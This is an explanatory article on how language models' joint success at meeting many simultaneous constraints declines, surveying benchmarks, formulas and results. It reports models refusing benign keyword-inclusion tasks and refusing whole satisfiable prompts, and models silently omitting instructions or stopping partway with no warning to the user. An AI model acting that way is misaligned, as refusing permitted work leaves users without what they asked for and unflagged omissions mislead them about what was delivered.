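# How the reliability of language models falls as interacting constraints accumulate

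## What counts as a constraint, an interaction and a reliable answer

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, called the prompt. Current models usually carry out a single clear instruction well, but they fail more often when one answer has to satisfy many conditions. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to measure how steeply reliability falls as conditions are added, and to find out why. Their test cases include essays with odd spelling rules, timetables, long conversations and patients who take several medicines.

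Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for a short essay about renewable energy under four conditions. The essay must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

Suppose a model returns three paragraphs of two sentences each, with all three required words and no word over the limit, but the second paragraph contains the sentence "Wind farms add no carbon to the air." The word "the" breaks the ban on the letter "e". Changing it to "our" would fix the essay, but if the essay goes straight to a program that accepts only text without an "e", the program will reject all of it, even though it meets the other three conditions. Partial success is sometimes still useful, since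 a human reader might accept a fourth paragraph, but a prescription that suits the illness is unacceptable if it ignores the patient's allergy.

A constraint is a condition that an answer must meet. It can be an instruction, such as the letter ban, a rule of the task, such as one class per room at a time, or a fact about the case, such as the allergy. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines constraints more narrowly, as instructions that shape the output beyond the core task. Its distinction between task and constraint is still useful. Writing about renewable energy is the task here, and the four conditions limit how a model may do it.

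The load, k, is the number of constraints that apply to one answer at the same time. Vasileva counts four in a prompt like this one. Another tester could count seven, because the paragraph rule contains two conditions and the word list contains three. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, asks for atomic instructions, meaning that each has only a right or a wrong outcome and cannot be split into smaller requirements. To meet this standard, Kutomanov uses rules that each replace one word with another in a nonsensical text. Most tests use more complex instructions, so a load of ten in one study may not be equivalent to a load of ten in another.

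### One constraint at a time, and all of them at once

The rate alone is how often a model meets a constraint when it is the only one given. To find it for the letter ban, a tester would request many essays with no other condition and count the share that contain no "e". Once k constraints apply together, two further measures come into play. The per-constraint rate is the average share of the constraints that the answers meet. The joint success rate is the share of answers that meet every one of them. For m answers under k constraints each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if answer i meets constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then:

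per-constraint rate = (1/mk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

joint success rate = (1/m) · Σᵢ (sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · … · sᵢₖ)

A single miss turns the product for that answer to zero, which is the strictness that the essay example calls for.

The per-constraint rate does not determine the joint rate. Ten essays under four conditions make 40 checks, and if ten of those checks fail, the per-constraint rate is 75%. The joint rate is zero if each essay fails one check, but 70% if all ten failures fall in three essays (four, four and two), because the other seven essays pass. If failures are unrelated, the expected joint rate is the product of the per-constraint rates, known as the independence prediction.

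A model is reliable at a given load if its joint success rate at that load is high. Papers use different names for this rate and for the per-constraint rate. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the widely used IFEval test, reports "instruction-level" accuracy for single constraints and "prompt-level" accuracy for all the constraints in a prompt together. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls the same two quantities the constraint success rate and the instruction success rate, so "instruction" refers to a single constraint in IFEval but to the whole set in AGENTIF. The two rates in AGENTIF also weight instructions differently. The per-constraint rate pools constraints from all instructions, so an instruction with thirty constraints counts for more than one with five, while the joint rate counts each instruction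 once.

### Who decides whether an answer passes

A verifier is a program that decides by fixed rules whether an answer meets a constraint, so the same text always gets the same verdict. For the letter ban it searches the text for an "e", and for the length rule it measures each word. The verdict still depends on small choices in how the rules are written. Vasileva has to specify in the prompts that "state-of-the-art" is one word. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that ends with the required postscript but fails a plain text match because the model put the sentence in bold, which added formatting marks. They therefore report both a strict score and a loose one, which strips out formatting and an opening or closing line before checking. The loose score can wrongly pass an answer that breaks a word limit, because removing the first line can bring it within the limit. In *Instruction Stacking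 Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) revised their verifiers after a pilot audit, and the revision reversed 8% of the verdicts.

No fixed rule can decide whether an essay has a funny tone, so testers use a model judge, a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets the constraint. In preliminary experiments for *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) found that model judges coped with open-ended questions but did badly at counting, judging text length and detecting whether a keyword was present. They combined model judges with fixed rules. Qi and colleagues also combine the two. To check that an abstract has at least 100 words, they use a model to find the abstract and a program to count the words.

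Vasileva avoids model judges entirely. If language models lose track of constraints as the load grows, a judge with the same weakness will be least trustworthy on the answers with the most constraints, which are the ones that matter most here. Kutomanov cites some evidence for this concern, a comparison by Harada and colleagues in which answers to ten instructions scored 0.657 with a model judge and 0.213 with a programmatic check. But strict verification leaves out coherence, tone and factual accuracy, so the firmest measurements of the effects of load concern things a program can count, which are often not what a user cares about most.

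### Four ways for constraints to be related

Two constraints on the same answer can stand in any of these relations:

- They merely apply together: use the word "solar", and write three paragraphs.
- One applies only if another condition holds: describe the painting in English if it shows an animal, otherwise in Chinese.
- Both draw on the same feature of the answer: write exactly five sentences, and let their first letters spell DREAM.
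- They cannot both be met: never use the letter "e", and include the word "telephone".

An interaction is a relation between constraints in which applying one changes what it takes to meet another, or how likely a model is to meet it. The "solar" and three-paragraph constraints do not interact in any obvious way. A model may still meet each of them less often when both are present, because it has more to keep track of. This is an effect of load, and distinguishing it from interaction is one of the harder problems in this field.

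In the painting example, which comes from Wen and colleagues, the language of the answer depends on whether the painting shows an animal. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, which shows none, so the answer should be in Chinese, and even a good description in English fails. The model has to work out which rule applies before it can follow it. Wen and colleagues also describe chains, in which a later task may depend on the result of an earlier one, and nested conditions, in which one branch leads to further branches. When they sampled requests from a commercial chat service, they found the branching and nested forms mainly in professional use. A condition can also depend on the answer itself. Qi and colleagues describe formatting rules that apply only if the model chooses to use that formatting. Their checking procedure drops a constraint whose condition never arises, so the number of constraints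 to check is not fully fixed until the model has answered.

When constraints depend on the same feature of an answer, one mistake can break several of them. An answer with six sentences breaks both the five-sentence rule and the DREAM rule, and getting the count right helps with both. Constraints that share a feature can also limit each other arithmetically. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) sets aside at least ten words for each paragraph, so a demand for three paragraphs rules out any word limit below 30. Some conflicts appear only when three or more constraints are combined. Vasileva gives the example of an answer that must have exactly 50 words, six sentences and at least ten words in every sentence. Any two of these conditions can be met together, but not all three, because six sentences of at least ten words need at least 60 words.

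Whether two constraints contradict each other often depends on a detail. The essay prompt can be satisfied as it stands, but replacing "wind" with "turbine" would make it impossible, because "turbine" contains the banned letter "e". Replacing "wind" with "algorithm" would respect the letter ban but break the length limit, because "algorithm" has nine letters. Some constraints that seem to contradict each other can still be satisfied together. Zhou and colleagues give five paragraphs in under 20 words as an example of conflicting instructions, although five paragraphs of three words each would technically satisfy both.

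Anand and Chattaraj separate pairs of constraints that are logically impossible to satisfy together from pairs that a model could satisfy but does not. One of their examples shows how easily the two are confused. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini received eight instructions for one answer, including one to reply in JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. It produced valid JSON and met three other instructions, but missed four: a closing summary line, a short title, a section heading and a ban on capital letters. Anand and Chattaraj attribute all four misses to the choice of JSON. A bare summary line after the data would make the JSON invalid, but the capital letters look avoidable, because JSON permits lowercase names. The output included no warning that half of the instructions had not been met.

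### Why medicines are the standard picture

Doctors faced this problem long before language models existed. A patient with several illnesses at once (multimorbidity) may have a good reason to take each drug, but the combination can be dangerous. Taking several medicines, most often five or more, is usually called polypharmacy. *Appropriateness over Numbers* describes that threshold as a pragmatic convention that doesn't mark a biological boundary.

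The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of drugs. Each of n drugs can pair with n − 1 others, but n(n − 1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three.

| Drugs | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 15 | 105 | 455 |

Going from five drugs to fifteen triples the list and multiplies the number of pairs by more than ten. The formula counts all the pairs a prescriber has to consider, whether or not they do harm. Potentially serious combinations also become more common as the number of drugs rises. *The rising tide of polypharmacy and drug-drug interactions* reports them in 10.9% of people on two to four drugs and 80.8% of those on fifteen or more.

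Checking every pair can still miss an interaction among three. *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* concerns three common types of medicine that together can cause sudden kidney damage. Certain blood-pressure drugs widen the vessel that leads out of the kidney's filter. Diuretics reduce the volume of fluid in the bloodstream. Anti-inflammatory painkillers stop the vessel that feeds the filter from widening to compensate. Each lowers filtration in a different way, and together they can lower it drastically.

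Pairs also multiply quickly in written instructions, where four constraints make six pairs and twelve make 66. Vasileva's software drew constraints at random from a pool of 36 and rejected about 32% of the sets of four and about 98% of the sets of twelve, because the constraints in them could not all be satisfied at once. The medical case is harder in one respect, because a doctor or model reading a list of five drugs has to know from other sources how the drugs in each of the ten pairs interact.

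### Where the question comes from

Early tests of instruction following covered almost none of this. IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale released in November 2023, has 25 types of checkable instruction and 541 prompts. Each prompt combines a base request with one to three instructions. The researchers removed illogical combinations, rephrased the rest for variety and checked the results by hand. They wanted an objective score without human graders or model judges, and a few instructions per prompt were enough for that.

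Real prompts can contain far more constraints than benchmark prompts. Qi and colleagues counted an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction in instructions from 50 working agent applications, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task, compared with 1.5 in IFEval. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collects 407 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before a user's first message. Those for chat assistants average 5,630 words. Across all 407 prompts, 4,725 lines contain an emphatic marker such as NEVER or IMPORTANT, about twelve per prompt. Most of the prompts are leaked or reconstructed. Not all the emphatic lines apply to every reply, since the largest group governs tool use.

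Many deployed prompts have few constraints. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) found an average of 2.28 constraints in about 57,600 prompts from public software code. More than a quarter had none, nearly 14% had five or more, and one had 155. The collection covers Python programs that call a model in two common ways, and it largely leaves out agents, which have the long lists of constraints. Vasileva estimates that typical deployed systems have two to six high-level constraints, plus unwritten norms.

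## How small error rates multiply when every constraint must hold

Small error rates matter even with the two to six constraints that Vasileva considers typical. Suppose a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its failures are unrelated. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 meet the first constraint, and 95% of those, about 902, also meet the second. About 735 meet all six constraints, and if there are ten, about 599 meet all ten.

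Each constraint multiplies the number of surviving answers by its own rate. If pⱼ is the rate at which a model meets constraint j when all k apply, then:

independence prediction = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ

If a model satisfies each of k constraints independently with probability p, it satisfies all of them with probability pᵏ. With ten constraints and a 95% rate on each, the joint rate is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The rate needed on each constraint to reach a given joint rate is the kth root of that joint rate. For a joint rate of 90% with ten constraints, that is 0.9^(1/10), or about 98.95%, so the error rate on each constraint has to fall nearly fivefold, from 5% to about 1%.

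| Rate on each constraint | Joint rate, k = 5 | Joint rate, k = 10 | Joint rate, k = 20 | First load with joint rate below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 693 |

The last column gives the 50% limit, the smallest load at which the joint success rate drops below one half. This limit is roughly inversely proportional to the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate can handle about ten times the load. When the error rates are small, their sum is approximately the share of answers that fail at least one constraint. For ten constraints with a 1% error rate each, the sum is 10% and the exact figure is 9.6%. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on solving problems reliably in steps, calls this sum the error budget.

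The average success rate can mislead when the constraints differ in difficulty. Suppose a model meets each of nine constraints 99% of the time and a tenth 60% of the time. The average rate is 95.1%, and raising it to the tenth power gives about 60% for meeting all ten. Multiplying the actual rates gives 55%, because the hard constraint alone rules out 40% of the answers.

### The range of possible joint rates

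The product is only a prediction, since failures may be related. Take 100 answers to prompts with ten constraints, and let each constraint fail in exactly five of them. If no answer fails twice, the failures spoil 50 answers and the joint rate is 50%. If the same five answers fail everything, the joint rate is 95%. The per-constraint rate is 95% in both cases. In general:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ − (k − 1) ≤ joint success rate ≤ the lowest of the rates

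When the expression on the left is negative, the lower bound is zero. *Odds Law* proves both bounds. The lower bound holds because the share of answers with at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the error rates. The upper bound holds because an answer that meets all the constraints also meets the hardest one.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that these are the tightest bounds the rates alone allow, because some pattern of failures reaches each of them. They are often too wide to be useful. With k constraints, the lower bound is zero whenever the average rate is 1 − 1/k or less, so ten constraints that are each met 90% of the time allow any joint rate from 0% to 90%.

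The rate at which answers satisfy two constraints together is higher than the product of the separate success rates if failures tend to occur in the same answers, and lower if they tend to occur in different ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a very strong tendency to fail together in chains of AI agents, where the same arithmetic applies to agents instead of constraints. When two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Multiplying the two success rates would badly underestimate how often both copies succeed.

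### A test with one to twelve constraints

These calculations take the success rates as given, but a model may also meet each constraint less often as more are added. Vasileva designed the Constraint Saturation Evaluation, published in August 2026, to measure this at every number of constraints from one to twelve. It draws on 36 types of constraint in eight groups. Some govern the whole answer, such as an exact word count, and others govern its vocabulary, format or sentence order. The rest include arithmetic, small logic puzzles and self-reference, such as requiring an answer to state its own word count correctly.

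For each prompt, software draws a set of constraints and discards the set if it detects a conflict. It then fills in details such as the target word count, shuffles the constraints and adds a topic. The details come from the same ranges however many constraints there are, so word counts are no stricter in a prompt with twelve constraints than in a prompt with one. Fifteen models answered 4,527 prompts, and verifiers made 369,753 checks. The results below use 314,108 of these checks and exclude about 56,000 from deliberately impossible prompts, which have a different purpose.

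Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate closely follows a simple curve:

per-constraint rate at load k = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

The decay factor, r, is the fraction of the per-constraint rate that remains after each added constraint. Here r is 0.922, so each new constraint lowers the rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the curve to results for one to eight constraints and used it to predict results for nine to twelve. The predictions were off by 0.2 percentage points on average. At twelve constraints, the curve gives 29.5%, and the models scored 29.2%.

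The joint success rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with twelve. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, had already found the same divergence in ten older models with up to ten compatible instructions. Vasileva's larger pool and wider range of loads make the shape of the decline easier to see. This selection of her models shows how much they differ:

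| Model | Per-constraint rate, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 12 | Decay factor | 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 0.973 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 0.977 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 0.863 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 64.6% | 53.8% | 42.4% | 0.943 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 0.721 | 3 |
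| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 0.947 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 0.769 | 1 |

Twelve of the fifteen models had a 50% limit of three or less. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint in at least half of its answers at a load of six, but not at seven.

Meeting every constraint half the time is a lenient standard for a working product. Vasileva's estimate that GPT-5.5 could meet a 90% target with up to about six constraints cannot be right. With six constraints, the model's per-constraint rate was 85.8%, and the joint rate (the share of answers that meet every constraint) can never exceed the per-constraint rate. With five, the per-constraint rate was 90.4%, so a joint rate of 90% would require almost all the failures to fall in the same few answers.

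The curve also predicts the average much better than it predicts individual models. A decay factor of 0.973 would leave GPT-5.5 with 74% of its starting rate after eleven more constraints, but it kept only 54%. DeepSeek's factor predicts a rate of about 2% at twelve constraints, but the model scored 11.6%. Ten of the fifteen models levelled off above their predicted rates, mainly because they kept meeting a few easy constraints however many they were given. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, which helps explain why the curve predicts it to within 0.2 points.

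Vasileva checked whether the prompts with more constraints also contained harder ones. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured by how often models met each one alone, did not vary significantly with the number of constraints. A constraint's position in the prompt made almost no difference. Vasileva also divided the prompts with each number of constraints into thirds by the difficulty of their constraints. With one constraint, models passed 94% of the easiest third and 44% of the hardest. With nine to twelve constraints, both pass rates were about 1.5%.

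### Why continuous tracking suffers more

Success rates fell much more for some constraints than for others as more were added. Models avoided a single forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 87% of the time with eight or more. They wrote an exact number of sentences essentially every time when that was the only constraint, but only 54% of the time across all numbers of constraints. Success rates fell from their starting level about twice as fast for constraints on an answer's overall structure as for constraints on its letters and words.

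Vasileva attributes the difference to how much tracking a constraint needs. Each verifier gives a partial score as well as a verdict, so an answer of 48 words scores 0.96 against a target of 50 but still fails. The average partial score minus the pass rate measures how often models come close without succeeding. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the partial score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%, a gap of 50 points. For the rule that an answer must include a list of required words, the gap was two points, because models either included the words or did not. Pass rates tended to fall faster for constraints with larger gaps (the rank correlation between the gap and the slope of the decline was −0.584).

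The product rule may explain why extra load does far more damage to constraints that depend on every word or sentence, even if it causes the same small loss of accuracy everywhere. A ban on repeated words, for example, must hold at every word. If a model has a 99% chance of avoiding a repeat at each of 50 words, it meets the constraint 61% of the time. If extra load lowers that chance to 98%, the rate falls to 36%. The same one-point drop in a single yes-or-no decision, such as whether to include a table, lowers the success rate by only one point. Vasileva proposes instead that word- and sentence-level constraints draw on a limited resource that other constraints use up, but the experiment does not measure such a resource.

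The explanation has exceptions. Banning a letter requires attention throughout the answer and has a gap of nearly 49 points, but its pass rate fell only from 47% alone to 45% with eight or more constraints. Most of the genuine violations came in the first fifth of the answer, which suggests that models tended to break the ban almost immediately or not at all. A ban on repeating any two-word sequence also kept 86% of its starting pass rate.

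Fourteen of the 36 constraint types, including most of the structural ones, depend on how the answer divides into sentences or lines. As the number of constraints grows, a structural constraint becomes more likely to share a prompt with others that restrict the same sentences. This interaction, rather than the difficulty of tracking more constraints, may explain part of the faster decline in compliance with structural constraints.

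### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so that the fall in joint success is mostly multiplication. The main evidence is the phi coefficient, φ, which measures how strongly two yes-or-no outcomes go together. For two constraints, let p₁₁ be the share of answers that fail both, p₀₀ the share that pass both, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ the shares that fail only the first or only the second. With q₁ and q₂ as the two failure rates:

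φ = (p₁₁ · p₀₀ − p₁₀ · p₀₁) / √(q₁(1 − q₁) · q₂(1 − q₂))

φ is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the same answers always fail both constraints. It is negative if the failures tend to avoid each other. Suppose two constraints each fail in 20 of 100 answers. Unrelated failures would coincide in about four answers, and a φ of 0.067 raises that to about five.

Vasileva found an average correlation (φ) of 0.067 across 601 pairs of constraints, and just over half of the pairs were within 0.05 of zero. Vasileva calculated φ separately for each model and accounted for the number of constraints, because all constraints fail more often with weak models and crowded prompts, which would otherwise make unrelated constraints look connected.

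The few high φ values come from pairs of constraints on the same feature of the answer. For example, an exact sentence count and an initial-letter rule such as DREAM had a φ of 0.501. Only one pair had a φ below −0.05, so there was almost no sign that failing one constraint makes failing another less likely.

The joint success rate is far higher than it seems it should be if constraints failed independently. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint success rate was about 41%, and 0.41⁸ is 0.08%. The observed joint rate was 5.7%, about seventy times higher.

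Much of the gap comes from averaging over models. If one model meets each constraint 72% of the time and another 10%, both with independent failures, their average rate is 41%. With eight constraints, the strong model succeeds on 0.72⁸ of its answers, or 7.2%, and the weak one almost never does. Their average joint rate is 3.6%, about 45 times higher than 0.41⁸, even though each model's failures are independent. This is because the strong model's joint rate is about 7 percentage points above 0.41⁸, while the weak model's is less than 0.1 points below it.

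The same calculation for the fifteen real models, raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging the results, gives about 1.5%. More than nine-tenths of that average comes from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Differences between models therefore explain a large part of the discrepancy, but the observed rate is still almost four times higher.

Something must also be happening within individual models. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints at a load of five, and 0.802⁵ is 33%. But its 50% limit is six, so at five it must have met every constraint in at least half of its answers. There are several possible reasons:

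- Prompts differ in difficulty. A model can do well on a prompt with five easy constraints and badly on one with five hard ones, and averaging over prompts then has the same effect as averaging over models.
- Some failures break everything at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed, and a refusal usually misses most of the constraints together.
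- Weak correlations add up, since eight constraints form 28 pairs.

The last effect can be larger than one might expect from a φ of 0.067. If a model meets each of eight constraints 80% of the time and the outcomes are independent, it meets all eight 17% of the time. If every pair of outcomes instead has a φ of 0.067, the joint rate is 24% under the beta-binomial distribution, one standard model of correlated outcomes. Other distributions with the same φ would give different rates, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often larger groups succeed together. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any given pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three can succeed together anywhere from 33% to 46.5% of the time.

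The correlation φ between two constraints' failures depends on how often each constraint fails. If one constraint fails in 5% of answers and another in 50%, φ cannot exceed 0.23, even when every failure of the first is also a failure of the second. A low φ between an easy constraint and a hard one is therefore weak evidence that their failures are unrelated.

Vasileva also compared the observed joint rates with the products of the individual constraints' rates, and found that the joint rates were higher at every load up to eleven constraints. The reported excess with a single constraint is 26 points, which cannot reflect a relation between constraints. It arises because the comparison uses each constraint's rate over all loads, which is much lower than its rate when it is the only constraint. At eight constraints, where the overall rates are closer to the actual ones, the excess was about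 four points.

The shape of the decline is also evidence against simple independence. If the average rates followed the fitted curve and failures were independent, each added constraint would cut the joint rate by a larger fraction than the last. Going from one constraint to two would preserve 61% of the joint rate, but going from seven to eight would preserve only 23%. The observed joint rate instead kept about 69% of its previous value at almost every step, partly because the remaining successes come increasingly from the strongest models.

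The evidence supports only the narrower claim that most pairs of constraints in this test fail almost independently within one model at one load. It does not justify multiplying rates averaged over different models and prompts, and it does not fully support Vasileva's conclusion that only better per-constraint rates can improve joint success. In a model that often refuses whole prompts, a single cause may account for a large share of the failures.

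Near-independence may also depend on the task. An earlier version of the study, with 30 constraints and 14 models, found a lower average φ of 0.017 for text. But when Vasileva asked models to select items from images under several constraints, the average φ was 0.89. Models that misperceived the scene tended to fail every constraint, while the performance of models that perceived it accurately barely fell as constraints were added.

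### What the design leaves out

The screening for impossible sets removed 61% of draws at six constraints, 82% at eight and about 98% at twelve. The models were therefore never tested on the strongest interactions, and the low average φ reflects only combinations that passed the screen. The screening also changes the mix of constraints as their number grows, because those that conflict with many others rarely appear in a prompt with twelve. Vasileva showed that the remaining constraints are no easier on their own, but they may still be easier to combine. An unscreened set of twelve real requirements would still contain the conflicts.

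The test also covers only conjunction, where every constraint applies from the start and all must hold. It has no branches that determine which rule applies, and no steps that depend on earlier results. A mistake at a branch can make the rest of the answer wrong, so failures might cluster far more in tasks with branches.

Some of the measured decline comes from models running out of tokens, the word fragments they write in. Most models could write up to 4,096 tokens, including any written reasoning, but Claude 4.7 Opus was allowed 16,384. With the smaller allowance, it would have ranked tenth instead of second. In a separate run with a larger allowance, DeepSeek's decay factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877 and its 50% limit from three to five. For at least these two models, the decay factor depends partly on the token allowance the tester chose.

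Formatting had a similar effect. Vasileva asked models to put their final answer between markers so that the verifiers would ignore everything else. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in only 47% of its responses and DeepSeek in 73%. When the markers were missing, the verifiers checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. Omitting the markers is a failure to follow an instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have met the other constraints.

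The verifiers also made mistakes. An audit of near misses found several faults, and Vasileva corrected most of them before the final analysis. One remained in the verifier for an ordering puzzle, where about 27% of the sampled failures were correct answers in an unexpected layout. Some answers also passed when they should have failed, since 82% of those that passed the code-block constraint contained empty blocks.

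Finally, the 50% limits depend on how hard the constraints are. Vasileva adjusted each type in a pilot with three models, aiming for a success rate between 20% and 80% when the constraint was given alone, so that results would not start near zero or stay near 100%. This makes the decline easy to measure, but it also makes it start early. With an average success rate of about 71% for constraints given alone, independent failures would bring the joint rate down to about 50% at only two constraints, even if adding constraints never made any single one harder to satisfy. Simpler constraints would give the same models much higher limits.

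## Many instructions of the same kind

One way to isolate the effect of quantity is to use easy instructions of the same kind, so that prompts with 20 and 200 instructions differ mainly in how many they contain.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a widely cited test of this kind, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* The model has to write a business report, and every instruction tells it to include an exact business term, such as "accountability" or "strategy". They took the terms from company filings to the US securities regulator, removed near-duplicates and kept the 500 that a small model predicted least well. They gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords, in steps of ten, with five random draws at each step, and used a program to search the reports for the words.

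A model could get a perfect score by listing the words. The test therefore repeated the request if the model included such a list, refused the task or wrote a text that failed a coherence check by a model judge. Kutomanov objects that requiring coherence makes the keywords less independent than they look, since each has to fit into one sensible text with all the others. At 500 keywords, OpenAI's o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

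The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of the 500 keywords. Jaroslawicz and colleagues describe three shapes of decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 included nearly every keyword when given up to about 150, then became less accurate and varied more between runs (threshold decay). GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a steady rate (linear decay). Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost accuracy steeply almost at once, then levelled off at 7% to 15% (exponential decay). Only exponential decay resembles the curve Vasileva fitted to mixed constraints.

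Most errors at high loads were omissions. Models could also fail by changing a word, such as by writing "accountable" instead of "accountability", but at 500 keywords Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 words for every one it changed. Most models' reports stayed about as coherent as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing.

### The same test a year later

*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes Arize's May 2026 rerun of IFScale. Arize ran the test using software for monitoring AI agents that it sells. It first retested three models from the original study. Their scores were within three percentage points of the 2025 results at low keyword counts and within about ten at 500 keywords, so an easier set-up is unlikely to explain the later results.

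The 2026 models included all 500 keywords. Arize had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words before it found their limits:

- GPT-5.5 included 99% of the keywords at loads of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000.
- Claude 4.7 Opus included only about half of the keywords at 5,000.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

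Some of the failures were new. Claude often refused the request, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed suspicious words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many requests. Beyond 5,000 keywords, Gemini sometimes used up its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway through with a note that a coherent report with 4,000 exact terms would not fit within practical limits. Software can detect the error from an outright refusal, but someone has to read a half-finished report to notice the problem.

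The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be noise, but the exact limits are less certain. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, and its totals include trial runs. Arize argues that developers can now give models instruction files with 2,000 entries, but concedes that a model that includes named words won't necessarily follow every other kind of instruction.

### Adding a few rules about structure

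Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested a mixture of mostly simple word rules. Each prompt asked for a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, an exact number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Each of the others required or banned a particular word. Programs checked every rule, and each figure below comes from 160 essays.

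| Model | Essays with no violation, 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Every model broke at least one rule in every essay when given 120 or 160 rules. Each added rule gives a model another chance to fail, but the share of essays with no violations fell much faster than that alone would explain. If Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did on average in the ten-rule prompts, and its failures had been independent, it would have met all 40 rules in about 77% of essays and all 80 in about 60%.

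The drop is more striking because the added rules were the easy ones. Eliav also scored the five permanent rules separately, and by 80 rules, models almost never met all five of those either. The study doesn't identify which of the five failed. Having to include dozens of required words may have made it harder to stay within the word limit, which would be an interaction between constraints as well as an effect of their number.

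Eliav also varied how the prompt presented the rules. Headed lists, plain text, prose and tables gave similar results for most models, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables once there were 40 rules. Its answers then often contained only what looked like the end of an internal check of the rules, with no essay. Placement had no consistent effect. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-constraint rate by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7.

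### A unit for measuring load

Even keywords are not uniform, because some fit a business report better than others. Kutomanov's word-replacement test, published in October 2026, uses no report. Its prompt contains a meaningless stream of one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone", which means the model must change every "lake" to "stone" and leave the other words alone. In one example, a 20-word text contains "james" and "reign" five times each, and two rules replace them with "hang" and "steal", so a single answer provides ten trials.

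A program works out the correct text for each trial in advance. Every word is a single token, so a model cannot replace half of it. The replacement words never appear in the original text and have no rules of their own, so following one rule never changes what another requires. The program compares the model's answer with the correct text line by line, so that one skipped word doesn't make everything after it look wrong.

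Kutomanov calls capacity the solution to an inverse problem because he sets the success rate and works out the load, whereas most tests set a load and measure the success rate. The calculation uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct replacement. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

Kutomanov demonstrated the method on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, with 642,430 trials. Under ideal conditions (the start of a short text, one rule and few words to replace), its estimated log-odds were 18.8. A 95% success rate requires about 5.0, after allowing for some prompts being harder than others. That leaves a reserve of 13.8 for additional rules to use up. The cost of a list of m rules is:

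C(m) = 0.43 · log₂ m + Σ 0.041 · (r^0.74 − 1), summed from r = 2 to m

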